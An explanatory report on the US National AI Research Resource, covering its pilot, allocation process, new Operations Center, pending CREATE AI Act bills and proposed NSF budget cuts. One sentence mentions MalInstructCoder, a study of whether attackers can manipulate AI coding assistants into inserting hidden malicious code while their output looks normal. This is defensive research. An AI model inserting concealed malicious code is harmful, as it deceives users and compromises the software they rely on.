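# The National AI Research Resource, the AI Action Plan and the proposed cuts to the National Science Foundation

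## What is the National AI Research Resource, and what has its pilot provided?

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a United States government program that gives academic researchers and teachers access to the powerful computers, datasets, trained models, software and instruction that AI work requires. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's university research, leads it together with other agencies and private partners. It began in January 2024 as the NAIRR pilot, and since September 2026 an NSF-funded Operations Center has been responsible for turning the pilot into a lasting service. NSF also supports university AI research outside this program. *AI Impacts*, an NSF fact sheet, puts the agency's share of federal support for AI research at US colleges and universities at roughly 25 percent.

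Universities need this kind of help mostly because training AI models costs so much. Models learn on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and the largest models need thousands of them. HPCwire reported in early 2023 that the task force that designed the NAIRR was quoting estimates of $50,000 to train a language model with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and $1.6 million for one with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, already had 175 billion. In *AI innovation*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, deBlanc-Knowles and Pan (2026) cite a Stanford report that academics with any computing for AI typically have one to eight chips. Data is also scarce because companies restrict access to theirs. Klosowski (2026) writes in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* that hospitals, too, often have good reasons to keep patient records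 inside their own systems.

Congress decides whether a program like this gets money. The president's budget request proposes spending for a fiscal year, which starts on October 1 of the previous calendar year, but it has no legal force. An authorization is a law that establishes a program and may set spending ceilings, but provides no money. An appropriation is the law that provides the money. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to establish the NAIRR in law, is a proposed authorization, so passing it would not by itself fund the NAIRR. Authorized sums are often never appropriated. For example, Congress set higher spending levels for NSF in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, but deBlanc-Knowles and Pan report that appropriations have since fallen well short of them.

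### The task force's plan and its price

*U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, an article Bates wrote for NSF, traces the idea to a letter to the research community about the urgent need for national AI infrastructure. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required NSF and the White House science office to form a task force. Its twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organizations, started work in June 2021 and published their final report on January 24, 2023.

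The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) puts the cost of the resource at roughly $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and software, with a new investment of $750 million every two years. Each generation of equipment would last six years, and the regular investments would keep what users have close to the state of the art. Running the program would cost $55 million to $65 million a year and outside evaluation another $5 million a year, which together add about $390 million over the six years.

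The estimate is a fairly simple extrapolation. In the passages that HPCwire quoted, the task force took one agency's spending on advanced computing in fiscal years 2016 to 2021, allowed for an oversubscription of about 125 percent, and concluded that the agency should have invested over $1 billion to serve about 19,000 users, or about $53 million per thousand users. The task force then assumed that the AI community would keep growing quickly. All the usage data predate ChatGPT, so the estimate is more likely too low than too high for 2026, although a dollar also buys more computing now.

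The NAIRR Task Force wanted a single federal agency to house the program, with a steering committee drawn from all the agencies that have a stake in AI research. An office inside the home agency would fund and oversee an independent "Operating Entity", which would run the portal and support users but would not operate all the computers itself. Outside providers would own the computers, and several agencies would pay for them. The resource would have two zones, an open one for ordinary science and a secure one for legally protected data. Congress would first authorize the program and appropriate funds. The Task Force included a pilot only as an option, to run in parallel so that researchers would not have to wait.

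### From executive order to pilot

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource. NSF opened the pilot on January 24, 2024, with ten other agencies and 25 outside partners, according to its announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024).

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the pilot continued, probably because NSF had already met the order's deadline and the machines belonged to universities, agencies and companies regardless of the order. Partners continued to join after the change of administration, including the cloud company Voltage Park. When it joined, NSF counted 12 federal agencies and 27 partners from outside government. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, reported that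 the pilot was set to expire in January 2026. The pilot continued past that date.

The pilot's priorities have changed. The 2024 call for proposals, preserved on the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page, included AI safety and climate among its focus areas. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), presented to applicants in September 2025, lists neither by name. It lists interpretability, security and trust, along with automation and an "AI-savvy workforce". Researchers can still propose projects on other subjects, but these get lower priority.

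### How a researcher gets an allocation

An allocation is an award of computing time or some other resource, as distinct from a grant of money. Some things need no application. Researchers can take open datasets and open models straight from the portal, according to NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a brochure. For computing time, or for access to certain commercial models, the procedure that Michael and Middelkoop set out in 2025 runs like this:

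1. The applicant checks eligibility. Researchers and educators at US universities, nonprofits and government bodies qualify, and so do start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. The project must have an AI component and everyone on it must work in the United States, though citizenship matters only for certain machines.
2. The applicant writes a request of at most three pages, covering the scientific goal, the amount of computing and storage, the technical support the team needs, and the team's experience.
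3. Two or more reviewers assess it in a roughly monthly round. They look at fit with the focus areas, readiness, feasibility, and whether the estimate of computing holds up.
4. A committee with a representative from every resource provider matches the successful projects to machines. It may cut the quantity or choose a different machine. Applicants who want only government resources can ask to stay invisible to the private partners.
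5. Successful applicants hear within three months, and getting onto the machine takes another one to three weeks. They then have up to 12 months, must share their results openly, and owe progress reports.

A start-up allocation is quicker and smaller. It covers one resource for up to three months, and reviewers answer within two weeks. It mainly lets a team measure how much computing its work uses before asking for more.

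That measurement matters because reviewers treat the estimate almost as a math problem. One request that Michael and Middelkoop considered excellent started from a known figure, about 500 GPU-hours to train the model once on an NVIDIA A100 chip, and multiplied it by 200 training runs. The team asked for 50,000 GPU-hours on one machine and 25,000 processor-hours on another with Intel chips. A second exemplary request was for access to OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month (tokens are the word fragments that such models read and write). It was priced at $1,335 a month, but the rates listed in the request give $1,375, so reviewers may overlook small errors.

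The allocation does not pay for the research itself, and the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says applicants should already have funding for it. Money for salaries and students has to come from another source, usually a grant. In *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, Antypas (2025) counted 11 federal agencies, including NSF, supporting researchers in the pilot, along with foundations and nonprofits.

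### Who supplies the machines

The pilot's core computing resources are public. The first 35 projects all went to government-backed systems, 27 to machines funded by NSF and eight to Department of Energy machines, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF, DOE Announce Selection of 35 National AI Research Resource Pilot Projects*. By September 2025, the newest federally supported systems on Michael and Middelkoop's list had a total of 1,360 NVIDIA H100-class chips, with 608 in Texas, 456 in Illinois, and the rest in San Diego, Pittsburgh and at Purdue. NAIRR users share some of these machines with users of ACCESS, an older program through which NSF also allocates computing time.

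Private partners make in-kind contributions, meaning computing time, software or expertise instead of money. NVIDIA's contribution of $30 million, of which $24 million is time on its cloud platform, is the largest with a stated value on NSF's published list. Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Others are much smaller. Anthropic offered ten researchers access to its Claude model for climate-related projects, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. UIDP, a network of universities and companies, put industry's contributions at $80 million a year, compared with the $30 million that NSF had invested. In-kind contributions are less certain than appropriated money, because they are presumably valued at the donors' own prices and donors can stop giving. In September 2025 the NVIDIA, Amazon and Google cloud offerings were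 all "on pause".

At the end of March 2025, Antypas counted 266 projects on agency resources and 172 on industry resources, with some projects in both groups. The largest computing awards involved industry and the Department of Energy.

### Data, secure computing and classrooms

Computing is the best-developed part of the NAIRR. For data, federal agencies have mostly opened up or pointed to collections they already held, such as NASA's and NOAA's scientific datasets and the Census of Agriculture. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI has added Dolma, a large open dataset for training language models. Researchers responding to an early NSF request for information described problems that were harder to fix. According to Antypas's summary, their fields lacked large datasets, cleaning data took a lot of work, and they struggled to use sensitive data while protecting privacy.

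NAIRR Secure, under the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, begins to address that last complaint, though NSF still describes the program's work as "exploring" privacy-preserving infrastructure. Datavant, one of its donors, has contributed $2.6 million worth of software access and staff expertise, including a platform for linking records about the same person without revealing that person's identity.

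NAIRR Classroom provides computing resources for courses. Southern Oregon University, which has few computers of its own for this work, uses an NSF-funded cloud at Indiana University to teach undergraduates basic machine learning, Bates reports. The pilot had reached about 6,000 students by early 2026, less than a third of the 20,000 places that one company, Vocareum, had offered on its online notebooks. Teaching therefore seems to be limited more by a shortage of prepared courses and instructors than by a shortage of equipment.

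### How much use the pilot has had

Reported counts for the pilot have risen steadily, although some are of awards and others are of projects or research teams. Bates gives more than 150 awards by late 2024, and Antypas counted 350 approved projects in April 2025. NSF reported over 400 research teams in September 2025, when it invited bids for the Operations Center, and over 600 teams in early 2026. It reported over 800 projects in September 2026, when it announced the center.

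Figures on rejected requests are rarer. The best are in Antypas's slides, which compare the 350 approvals with "600+ requests to date". The approval rate was therefore at most 58 percent at that point, though some of the other requests may still have been under review. The rate doesn't show how much successful applicants received, because the matching committee can approve a project but reduce its hours.

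The projects vary in size and kind. A Cornell team used a start-up allocation to build and test KnotGym, a simulated 3D environment in which AI systems look at images of a rope and try to tie or untie it. The systems did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex. The team presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR supercomputing time for MalInstructCoder, a test of whether an attacker can manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looks normal, and found that this was a real risk. David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas to train AI on how antibodies and other proteins interact.

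The first two examples come from NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, where the agency also writes that the work would otherwise have been "difficult or impossible" for many teams. That is plausible for Lafayette but less obvious for a Nobel laureate's laboratory. NSF chose the examples and offers no comparison with rejected applicants, whose experience might show what researchers do without an allocation.

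### What one large donation comes to

Voltage Park promised to donate one million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H100, where a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one chip. That equals about 114 GPUs running continuously for a year. Divided evenly among 800 projects, it would give each one 1,250 GPU-hours, or about six and a half days on a server with eight GPUs.

Nobody would divide Voltage Park's million H100-hours evenly, because an equal share would cover only about five of the 200 training runs in the model request. That request is for 50,000 A100-hours. The team measured an H100 as about twice as fast as an A100, so it would need about 25,000 H100-hours, and the million would be enough for about 40 such teams.

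The public money is also small compared with the plan. deBlanc-Knowles and Pan put the NAIRR's funding at about $30 million a year as of fiscal year 2026. The task force's $2.6 billion works out to about $430 million a year, so the program has run on about 7 percent of that. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the $30 million probably excludes most of NSF's spending on the supercomputers themselves and certainly excludes the donations. Adding UIDP's $80 million raises the share to about a quarter.

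People disagree about whether hardware is the main problem. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a blog post by the vendor Granted AI, argues that the "binding constraint" was never the number of GPUs. On this view, a researcher at a regional university had no obvious place to apply, nobody to ask when a job failed, and no assurance that the resource would still exist in eighteen months. That is probably right for a newcomer who needs a few hundred hours, and an operations center can fix these problems cheaply. But deBlanc-Knowles, who co-chaired the task force, wrote with Pan in June 2026 that researchers still had trouble getting computing. A better help desk would not help a team whose 50,000-hour request the matching committee has to cut.

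## What did the AI Action Plan ask for, and what has been built since?

The White House backed both remedies, more computing and better organization, in "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which it published on July 23, 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws and policies. The NAIRR appears in three recommendations:

- Work with technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models, data and software through the NAIRR pilot.
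- Set up a "lean and sustainable" operation to run the NAIRR, so that more researchers and educators can reach these resources.
- Help a financial market for computing time to mature, so that start-ups and academics can buy large amounts without a long contract.

All three are in the plan's section on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The White House reasons that academics often need a model's inner workings and training data to run rigorous experiments. Academics also need computers to run the model.

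The plan recommends actions to federal agencies but appropriates no money. Its NAIRR recommendations have no dollar figure, deadline or target number of users, so an agency could claim to have followed them after doing very little. Agencies have to pay for any work on the recommendations from the money Congress gives them anyway. An NSF spokesperson told the trade publication FedScoop that the agency's normal appropriations would cover the new operations center (*NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*).

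### A market for computing time

The market is the least familiar of the three ideas. According to the plan, anyone who wants large-scale computing must often sign a long-term contract with one of the giant cloud companies, which most academics and many start-ups cannot afford. The White House modelled its proposal on commodity markets. In a spot market, a buyer pays today's price for delivery now. In a forward market, buyer and seller agree today on a price for later delivery.

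Suppose a university team will need 25,000 hours on H100 chips in six months, when its data is ready. At today's spot price of $2 an hour (an invented figure), the hours would cost $50,000. The team signs a forward contract at $2.20 an hour, or $55,000. It saves $20,000 if the spot price has risen to $3 by then, and overpays by $17,500 if the price has fallen to $1.50. Either way, it knows the cost when it writes its grant budget, and it doesn't have to rent a cluster for a year to use it for two weeks. Companies with idle hours on long contracts could be the sellers.

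The first difficulty is that commodity markets need a standard unit, and GPU-hours vary a lot. A thousand chips on one fast network can train a model that a thousand scattered chips cannot. The second difficulty matters more for the NAIRR, whose users get their computing free. A market only helps people who have money to spend, so it might stretch a researcher's grant further but would not help a researcher without one.

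The plan gave this job jointly to the Commerce Department's standards institute, the White House science office and the NAIRR pilot, working with industry. NSF did not include it among the operations center's main duties for its first two years. So if a market is forming, it is probably forming elsewhere. The closest thing proposed for the NAIRR itself is a provision in two bills before Congress that would let NSF sell researchers extra computing at cost once they had used up a free tier.

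Progress on private contributions is also hard to see. NSF had 25 outside partners when the pilot opened, 28 private-sector partners in September 2025, and "over 25" when it announced the operations center a year later. These counts show no sign of the expansion the White House wanted, though they are a crude measure, since one large donor can contribute more than ten small ones.

### The Operations Center

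NSF moved much faster on operations. On September 2, 2025, six weeks after the plan came out, it posted solicitation 25-546, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). The solicitation cites the plan's recommendation and repeats its "lean and sustainable" wording. It offered one award of up to $35 million over up to five years. The award is a cooperative agreement, under which NSF stays involved in the work, and a program office inside the agency oversees the operations center. Proposals were due on February 4, 2026.

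The center has three main jobs in its first 24 months. It has to set up a management structure and measures of success. It has to build a single web portal, connect data and other resources to it, and convene a forum of users who elect their own chair and board. It also has to work with the teams that already run the pilot, which NSF funds separately, while planning how to take over their functions. A researcher who applies for computing time in 2027 may therefore use a new website but still deal with the pilot's staff.

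NSF will review the center's performance after 24 months, around September 2028, and agree on new milestones with it. Kelley describes the NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure, but the center's award lasts only five years. NSF may renew it for another five, depending on the NAIRR's priorities, the center's performance and the money available.

NSF also ruled out three uses of the money. The center may not:

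- carry out research projects of its own;
- buy or operate the computers on which researchers do their work, although it may run minor supporting systems;
- run competitions to select and fund the resources that the NAIRR offers.

The San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego won the award, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at the University of Texas at Austin. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reported on September 1 that the award is for the full $35 million over five years. Frank Würthwein, who heads the San Diego center, directs the new center. Four of its five leaders come from San Diego, in line with NSF's demand for strong central management. The fifth, Maytal Dahan, comes from Texas, where her group already builds portals for scientific computing. The NAIRR portal will reuse that software.

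The team is experienced, but San Diego and Texas also run machines that NAIRR researchers use, so the center will coordinate its own hosts along with their competitors for NSF money. The ban on running competitions is a sensible safeguard because it leaves NSF to decide whose computers to fund.

NSF has built roughly the operating entity that the NAIRR task force proposed in 2023, but the funding gap looks enormous. The award provides $7 million a year, less than 2 percent of the about $430 million a year that the task force wanted.

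But the two figures cover different things. Most of the task force's estimate was for computers, data and software, which the center isn't meant to buy. A fairer comparison is with the $55 million to $65 million a year that the task force set aside for running the program. The center's $7 million is 11 to 13 percent of that. Even this comparison is a little unfair to the center, because NSF still pays the pilot's operating teams separately and the task force was budgeting for a much bigger resource than the center has to operate.

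### Where the computing and data are to come from

Since the center cannot buy research computers, other budgets have to fund the computing capacity. The biggest new source of capacity is probably the NSF Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which the Texas center leads. Dan Stanzione, the Texas center's executive director, told Bruch that the facility would provide the computing and data infrastructure NAIRR users need for large-scale work.

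NSF has also started a program with "expanding access to compute" in its title. Under *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), posted on July 31, consortia of universities, companies, charities and state governments can apply for awards of $4 million to $12 million over five years. NSF expects to make about ten awards a year, with no more than one per state or multi-state region, and has about $100 million available.

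That NSF money pays for coordination, technical staff, faculty training and course materials, but not for computing. Each consortium must pay for all of its own machines or cloud time. It must also show that it already has the computing or is acquiring it, and that the computing will be available for the full five years.

The argument for this design is that a supercomputer is a poor investment without specialists to help people use it, and money for staff is often harder to raise than money for hardware. If a $10 million award also persuades a state to spend $50 million on machines, researchers there gain far more than $10 million could have bought them. The argument against it is that the awards go to places that can raise the $50 million. NSF asks applicants to explain how they will serve smaller institutions and community colleges, which should help small colleges in states with a strong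 consortium. Small colleges in other states get nothing from the program unless someone nearby wins a planning grant.

The hubs are also only loosely connected to the NAIRR. NSF expects them to share resources and lessons with the NAIRR, but only encourages hubs that have their own machines to link those machines to national networks. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026, so the hubs are unlikely to add any capacity before 2027.

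NSF has acted more directly on data, announcing $83 million in awards under its Integrated Data Systems and Services program on July 22, 2026. Two of the projects are national in scale. FabAID, led by the Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin, is meant to link data repositories with computing resources, including the NAIRR, so that researchers can find and clean large datasets more easily. The National Data Platform, led by UC San Diego, is meant to link data, computing and AI tools across the country. Four smaller projects, at UCLA, UC Irvine, Tennessee and Arizona, are meant to grow from trials into national services. UC San Diego now leads both the operations center and one of the two main data systems the center has to connect, which should make the technical work easier.

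A second program, announced the same day, will pay research communities to make scientific datasets easier to use. Many can't be used outside the project that produced them, because outsiders can't access them or software can't read them without a lot of preparation. NSF's *Unlocking Dataset Value for AI-Enabled Scientific Discovery (AI Datasets)* lists an expected $100 million for about 50 awards, an average of about $2 million each. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's funding page of the same name gives a range of $60 million to $100 million. The first deadline for this program was also November 4.

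These programs address researchers' early complaints about scarce and messy data, but do less about their complaint over sensitive data. The Action Plan recommended secure computing environments at NSF and the Department of Energy for restricted federal data, but none of NSF's descriptions of the six data projects mentions restricted data. Handling it still seems to be the job of the pilot's NAIRR Secure program.

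Funding for the center, the hubs and the two data programs adds up to as much as $318 million, though NSF makes the hub funding "subject to the availability of funds". That is a large sum for an agency under budget pressure, and much of it goes to things researchers have asked for. But the center and the hubs can't spend their shares on research computing, and the other two programs are mainly about data.

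### The link to the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the White House's program to speed up scientific discovery with AI, and NSF's partners mention it often. Ashley Atkins, the operations center's deputy director, told Bruch that the center is "specifically aligned" with the mission because the center gives the wider research community access to computing, data and training. NSF makes a similar claim about the $83 million in data awards, as does the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) about the National Data Platform.

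So far the NAIRR and the Genesis Mission are linked mostly by purpose. Neither Atkins nor NSF describes the mission giving the NAIRR money or a guaranteed share of the mission's machines. The association may still help the NAIRR in budget negotiations, since officials are less likely to cut a program they can present as part of a White House priority. NSF cites a different White House document for the hubs, *Science: A New Golden Age*, a July 2026 report by the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

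### The NAIRR's standing in law

Congress has never passed a law establishing the NAIRR. NSF runs it under its general powers and could use those same powers to wind it down. The CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) would establish the NAIRR in law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in March 2025, and by 2026 it had 35 sponsors, 26 of them Democrats. The House Science Committee approved it 29-0 on June 25, 2026, after replacing the original text with a version by Obernolte and adding a requirement that NAIRR resources be interoperable.

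The replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), would require NSF's director to establish the NAIRR if the director determines that the pilot is successful. The director could then hold a competition to choose a nongovernmental organization to run it. That organization's duties would include providing a portal, training users and publishing annual reports. Eligibility would be much the same as in the pilot. NSF could charge fees but would have to keep a free tier. The text would also explicitly authorize other agencies to contribute money or equipment.

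The first "if" is the weak point because the bill has no test of success and no deadline for the decision. A director who didn't want the NAIRR could avoid ever making the finding, though refusing now would be awkward because NSF has already called the pilot a success many times. The condition is still odd in a bill meant mainly to make the program secure.

Obernolte's June version also drops a layer of oversight. The bill as introduced would have created a steering subcommittee for the NAIRR under the White House science office, according to MeriTalk's *House Members Take Another Swing at CREATE AI Act*. The task force had also wanted a steering committee of agencies. The June version leaves the director in charge, in coordination with an existing interagency committee. This is simpler, but it gives the other agencies less of a stake in a program that depends on their computers.

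The U.S. Senate's own version, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026), was introduced by two Republicans and two Democrats on April 29. It is firmer because it would require NSF to establish the NAIRR within a year of enactment, whatever the director thought of the pilot. A program office inside NSF would run the NAIRR and could delegate tasks to one or more outside organizations.

Neither bill provides money or suggests an amount. Many authorizations include a spending ceiling, which supporters can quote when they ask appropriators for funds. Leaving it out probably makes a unanimous vote easier. At the same committee session, members withdrew two amendments that would have authorized more money in a different AI bill. Passing the CREATE AI Act would therefore make the NAIRR harder to abolish but would not expand it.

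On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader proposal that also includes the NAIRR. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) announced the draft for public comment. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes one section that would establish the NAIRR in statute and another that would include it in a program for testing AI systems. Under Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), improved federal datasets could also go to the NAIRR pilot or its successor. The summary gives no funding figure for the NAIRR, but it lists $100 million a year for three years for the Commerce Department's AI standards center.

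Being part of a large bill could help the NAIRR, because small research programs often become law that way. It could also tie the NAIRR to a far more contentious proposal. The same draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

Progress after June was slow. At the start of September, the committee vote was still the last action the U.S. House of Representatives had recorded on H.R. 2385. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. In mid-September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon, although a research bill with no opponents in committee should be easier to pass than rules for AI companies. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, hoped the House would take up the CREATE AI Act and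 the other AI bills approved with it before this Congress ends, according to the Office of Rep. Lofgren. Any bill that has not become law by early January 2027, when this Congress ends, lapses, and its sponsors have to start again, as they did after the *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (AGORA, 2023) failed to pass.

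## How much was NSF to be cut, and what happened to the money for AI?

Whether or not the CREATE AI Act passes, the NAIRR depends on how much money NSF receives each year and how NSF divides it. The White House asked Congress to cut NSF by more than half for fiscal year 2026 (FY2026), and again for FY2027, while largely sparing AI. Congress rejected most of the FY2026 cut, but NSF then held back a large part of the research money Congress had provided for that year. Congress had not settled the FY2027 cut by early December 2026.

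### The first request

For FY2026 the White House requested $3,903 million for NSF, 56.9 percent less than the $9,060 million of the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). An early outline of the request, published in May 2025, asked Congress to keep funding for AI and quantum research at current levels, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025).

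The detailed request roughly did that. Its chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists AI spending across NSF at $635.65 million in FY2024 and a requested $655.23 million in FY2026. NSF had no breakdown for FY2025 at the time, so the 3.1 percent increase covers two years and is probably a small cut after inflation. AI's share of NSF's budget would have risen from 7 percent to about 17 percent, almost entirely because the rest of the budget would have shrunk.

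The situation is much worse in the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), which runs the NAIRR. Directorates are the large divisions into which NSF groups its fields.

| | FY2024 | FY2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF as a whole | $9,060m | $3,903m | −56.9% |
| AI, all directorates | $636m | $655m | +3.1% |
| AI within CISE | $342m | $285m | −16.8% |
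| CISE as a whole | $989m | $346m | −65.0% |
| CISE's shared computing and networks | $197m | $83m | −57.7% |

CISE would have lost $58 million in AI funding, while other fields would have gained AI funding. NSF planned to raise AI spending in biology from $20 million to $50 million, even as biology's total budget fell by 71.5 percent. AI's share of the biology budget would have grown from under 3 percent to 22 percent, and biologists would often have had the best chance of a grant if they proposed a project involving AI. So NSF was probably planning to fund more use of AI in other sciences and less research on AI itself.

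CISE's spending outside AI would have fallen from $647 million to $62 million, or about 90 percent. Some of the lost work also matters to AI, such as research on microelectronics and semiconductors, which would have been cut by 54 percent across NSF. NSF seems to have used a formula for much of this. CISE's spending on semiconductors, on wireless technology and on advanced manufacturing would each have fallen by 65.0 percent, the same as the directorate's total. Separate reviews of each program are unlikely to have produced the same number.

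The last line in the table is the part of the request that matters most for the NAIRR. It covers CISE's shared computing and networks, including federally funded machines that NAIRR projects use. NSF's *Summary Tables* show a proposed cut of $113 million to this line, nearly four times what Congress later set aside for the NAIRR pilot. Funding for research infrastructure across NSF, which includes telescopes and ships, would have fallen by a smaller share, 33 percent. The office in charge of this computing supports more than 25,000 researchers and students, according to a talk by one of its program officers, *Resources and Funding Opportunites for Research and Education* (Apon, 2026).

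Some of that infrastructure was also part of the AI total. NSF's *Research Infrastructure (RI) Funding, by Account and Activity* lists $96 million for all of CISE's infrastructure. Together with the $285 million for AI, that makes $381 million, but CISE's whole budget would have been only $346 million, so NSF must have counted at least $34 million as both infrastructure and AI. NSF warns that its AI figures may overlap with other topics, which is a reason not to treat the AI total as separate money for research grants.

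In the same request, NSF promised to continue supporting the NAIRR pilot, which it described as a proof of concept for a full NAIRR. The White House thus proposed to keep the program while cutting the budget for many of its computers by more than half.

### What Congress enacted for FY2026

The two committees that write NSF's spending bills both rejected a cut that large. The House committee proposed $7.0 billion for the agency. It wanted $25 million for the NAIRR pilot and a briefing on what the full NAIRR would need, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The Senate committee proposed $9.0 billion, including $30 million for the pilot, according to the Council's *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025).

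The final figures were much closer to the Senate's. After a 43-day government shutdown, negotiators agreed on $8.75 billion for NSF, 3.4 percent less than the year before, with $30 million for the NAIRR pilot. The House passed the package by 397 votes to 28 on January 8, 2026, according to the University of Colorado's *Overview of the Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development* (2026). NSF's total was about half the $17.8 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act had authorized for FY2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

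The $30 million is 0.3 percent of NSF's budget. If NSF pays for the new Operations Center from the same budget line, the center will use $7 million a year, almost a quarter of the $30 million.

NSF's main research account stayed at $7,176.5 million in the final FY 2026 appropriations. The 3.4 percent cut to NSF came from science education, which lost $234 million, and from the account that pays for the agency's own staff and operations, which lost $93 million. Congress provided the $355 million the White House had requested for operations. *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), from COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science, mistakenly reports a 14 percent cut to the research account because the earlier figure in its table includes science education, which has its own account, and the later one does not.

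Congress also tried to stop NSF from making the rejected cuts anyway. Lawmakers normally fund NSF by account and let the agency divide the money among its directorates. This time they also instructed that no directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its FY2024 level. For CISE, that meant a minimum of about $940 million, compared with the $346 million requested.

The instruction was in an explanatory statement, not in the act itself. The act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment* (2026), gives the statement the same effect as the explanation a House-Senate conference committee attaches to a bill. Agencies usually follow such explanations because they need Congress to fund them again the next year, but courts generally don't enforce them as law.

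### What changed without Congress

By then the administration had made several cuts of its own. In spring 2025, NSF canceled more than a thousand grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation. A team whose grant is canceled also loses money for salaries, which a NAIRR allocation does not cover.

President Trump also canceled $234 million, the full FY2025 appropriation for the account that pays for construction of NSF's major research facilities. Congress had labeled the money as emergency spending, which NSF could use only if the president accepted the label. In March 2025 he refused, on the grounds that the spending was not for a true emergency.

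One of those projects is the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, which the NAIRR is relying on for large-scale work. It survived the cancellation. The FY2026 request included money to build the facility, and Congress gave the construction account $251 million that year. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) would give the facility another $81.45 million, nearly half of the discretionary construction money. The cancellation may have delayed purchases or forced NSF to use money left over from earlier years, but the White House has treated this project much better than NSF's other shared computing.

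NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* also proposed shrinking the agency's workforce to 1,227 regular full-time employees through layoffs and reorganization, with spending on pay and benefits 14.9 percent below FY2024. Congress accepted the operations budget behind this plan but gave NSF more than twice the research money that the White House had requested, so a staff sized for a much smaller agency may have to review and manage far more grants. In January 2026, Apon told researchers that NSF was reorganizing and moving its headquarters at the same time.

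NSF then divided its FY2026 research money in a way that broke Congress's 5 percent limit. *IMHO*, a newsletter post on NSF's budget (Widder 2026), reports that the six traditional research directorates, including CISE, lost $860 million, or 16 percent, compared with FY2024, and that each lost more than the limit allowed. NSF's newest directorate, for technology and partnerships with industry, grew by 46 percent to $901 million, but its gain accounts for only a third of what the six lost. Most of the rest went to programs that span several fields, support services and polar research.

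CISE did better than most of the six directorates. Widder reports declines of 40 percent for social science, 27 percent for biology, 22 percent for geosciences and 17 percent for engineering. Applied to the FY2024 budgets, those percentages come to about $680 million, which leaves about $180 million in losses for CISE and the mathematical and physical sciences combined. Since each of those two fell by more than 5 percent, CISE's loss works out to between 5 and 12 percent. That is still a cut to a directorate that Congress meant to protect, but it is far below the 65 percent in the request.

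On October 2, 2026, the New York Times reported that NSF had also withheld $1.4 billion that Congress intended for research over the past year, about a fifth of the agency's main research budget. The report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), called this a way to work around Congress.

For the research account, the White House requested about $3.0 billion for FY2026 and Congress enacted $7.2 billion. After $1.4 billion was withheld, roughly $5.8 billion was left for its intended purpose. The $1.4 billion and the $860 million that the six directorates lost can't be added together, because they measure different things and may overlap.

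Some of the withheld money could still reach researchers. NSF's research appropriations normally stay available for two years, so the agency has until the end of September 2027 to award any money that it delayed but has not put to other uses.

### The second request and the December deadline

The White House published its FY2027 request on April 3, 2026, less than three months after the House voted 397 to 28 for a budget that rejected the first request. The new request sought $3,963 million for NSF in discretionary money, which Congress approves each year. This is 55 percent below the enacted FY2026 level. NSF gives the total as $4,863 million, but the extra $900 million is for an Antarctic research ship and would not fund computing.

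The request for AI is $655.23 million, the same as the year before. The figures for quantum science and biotechnology are also unchanged, so NSF probably carried them over without reassessing what those fields need.

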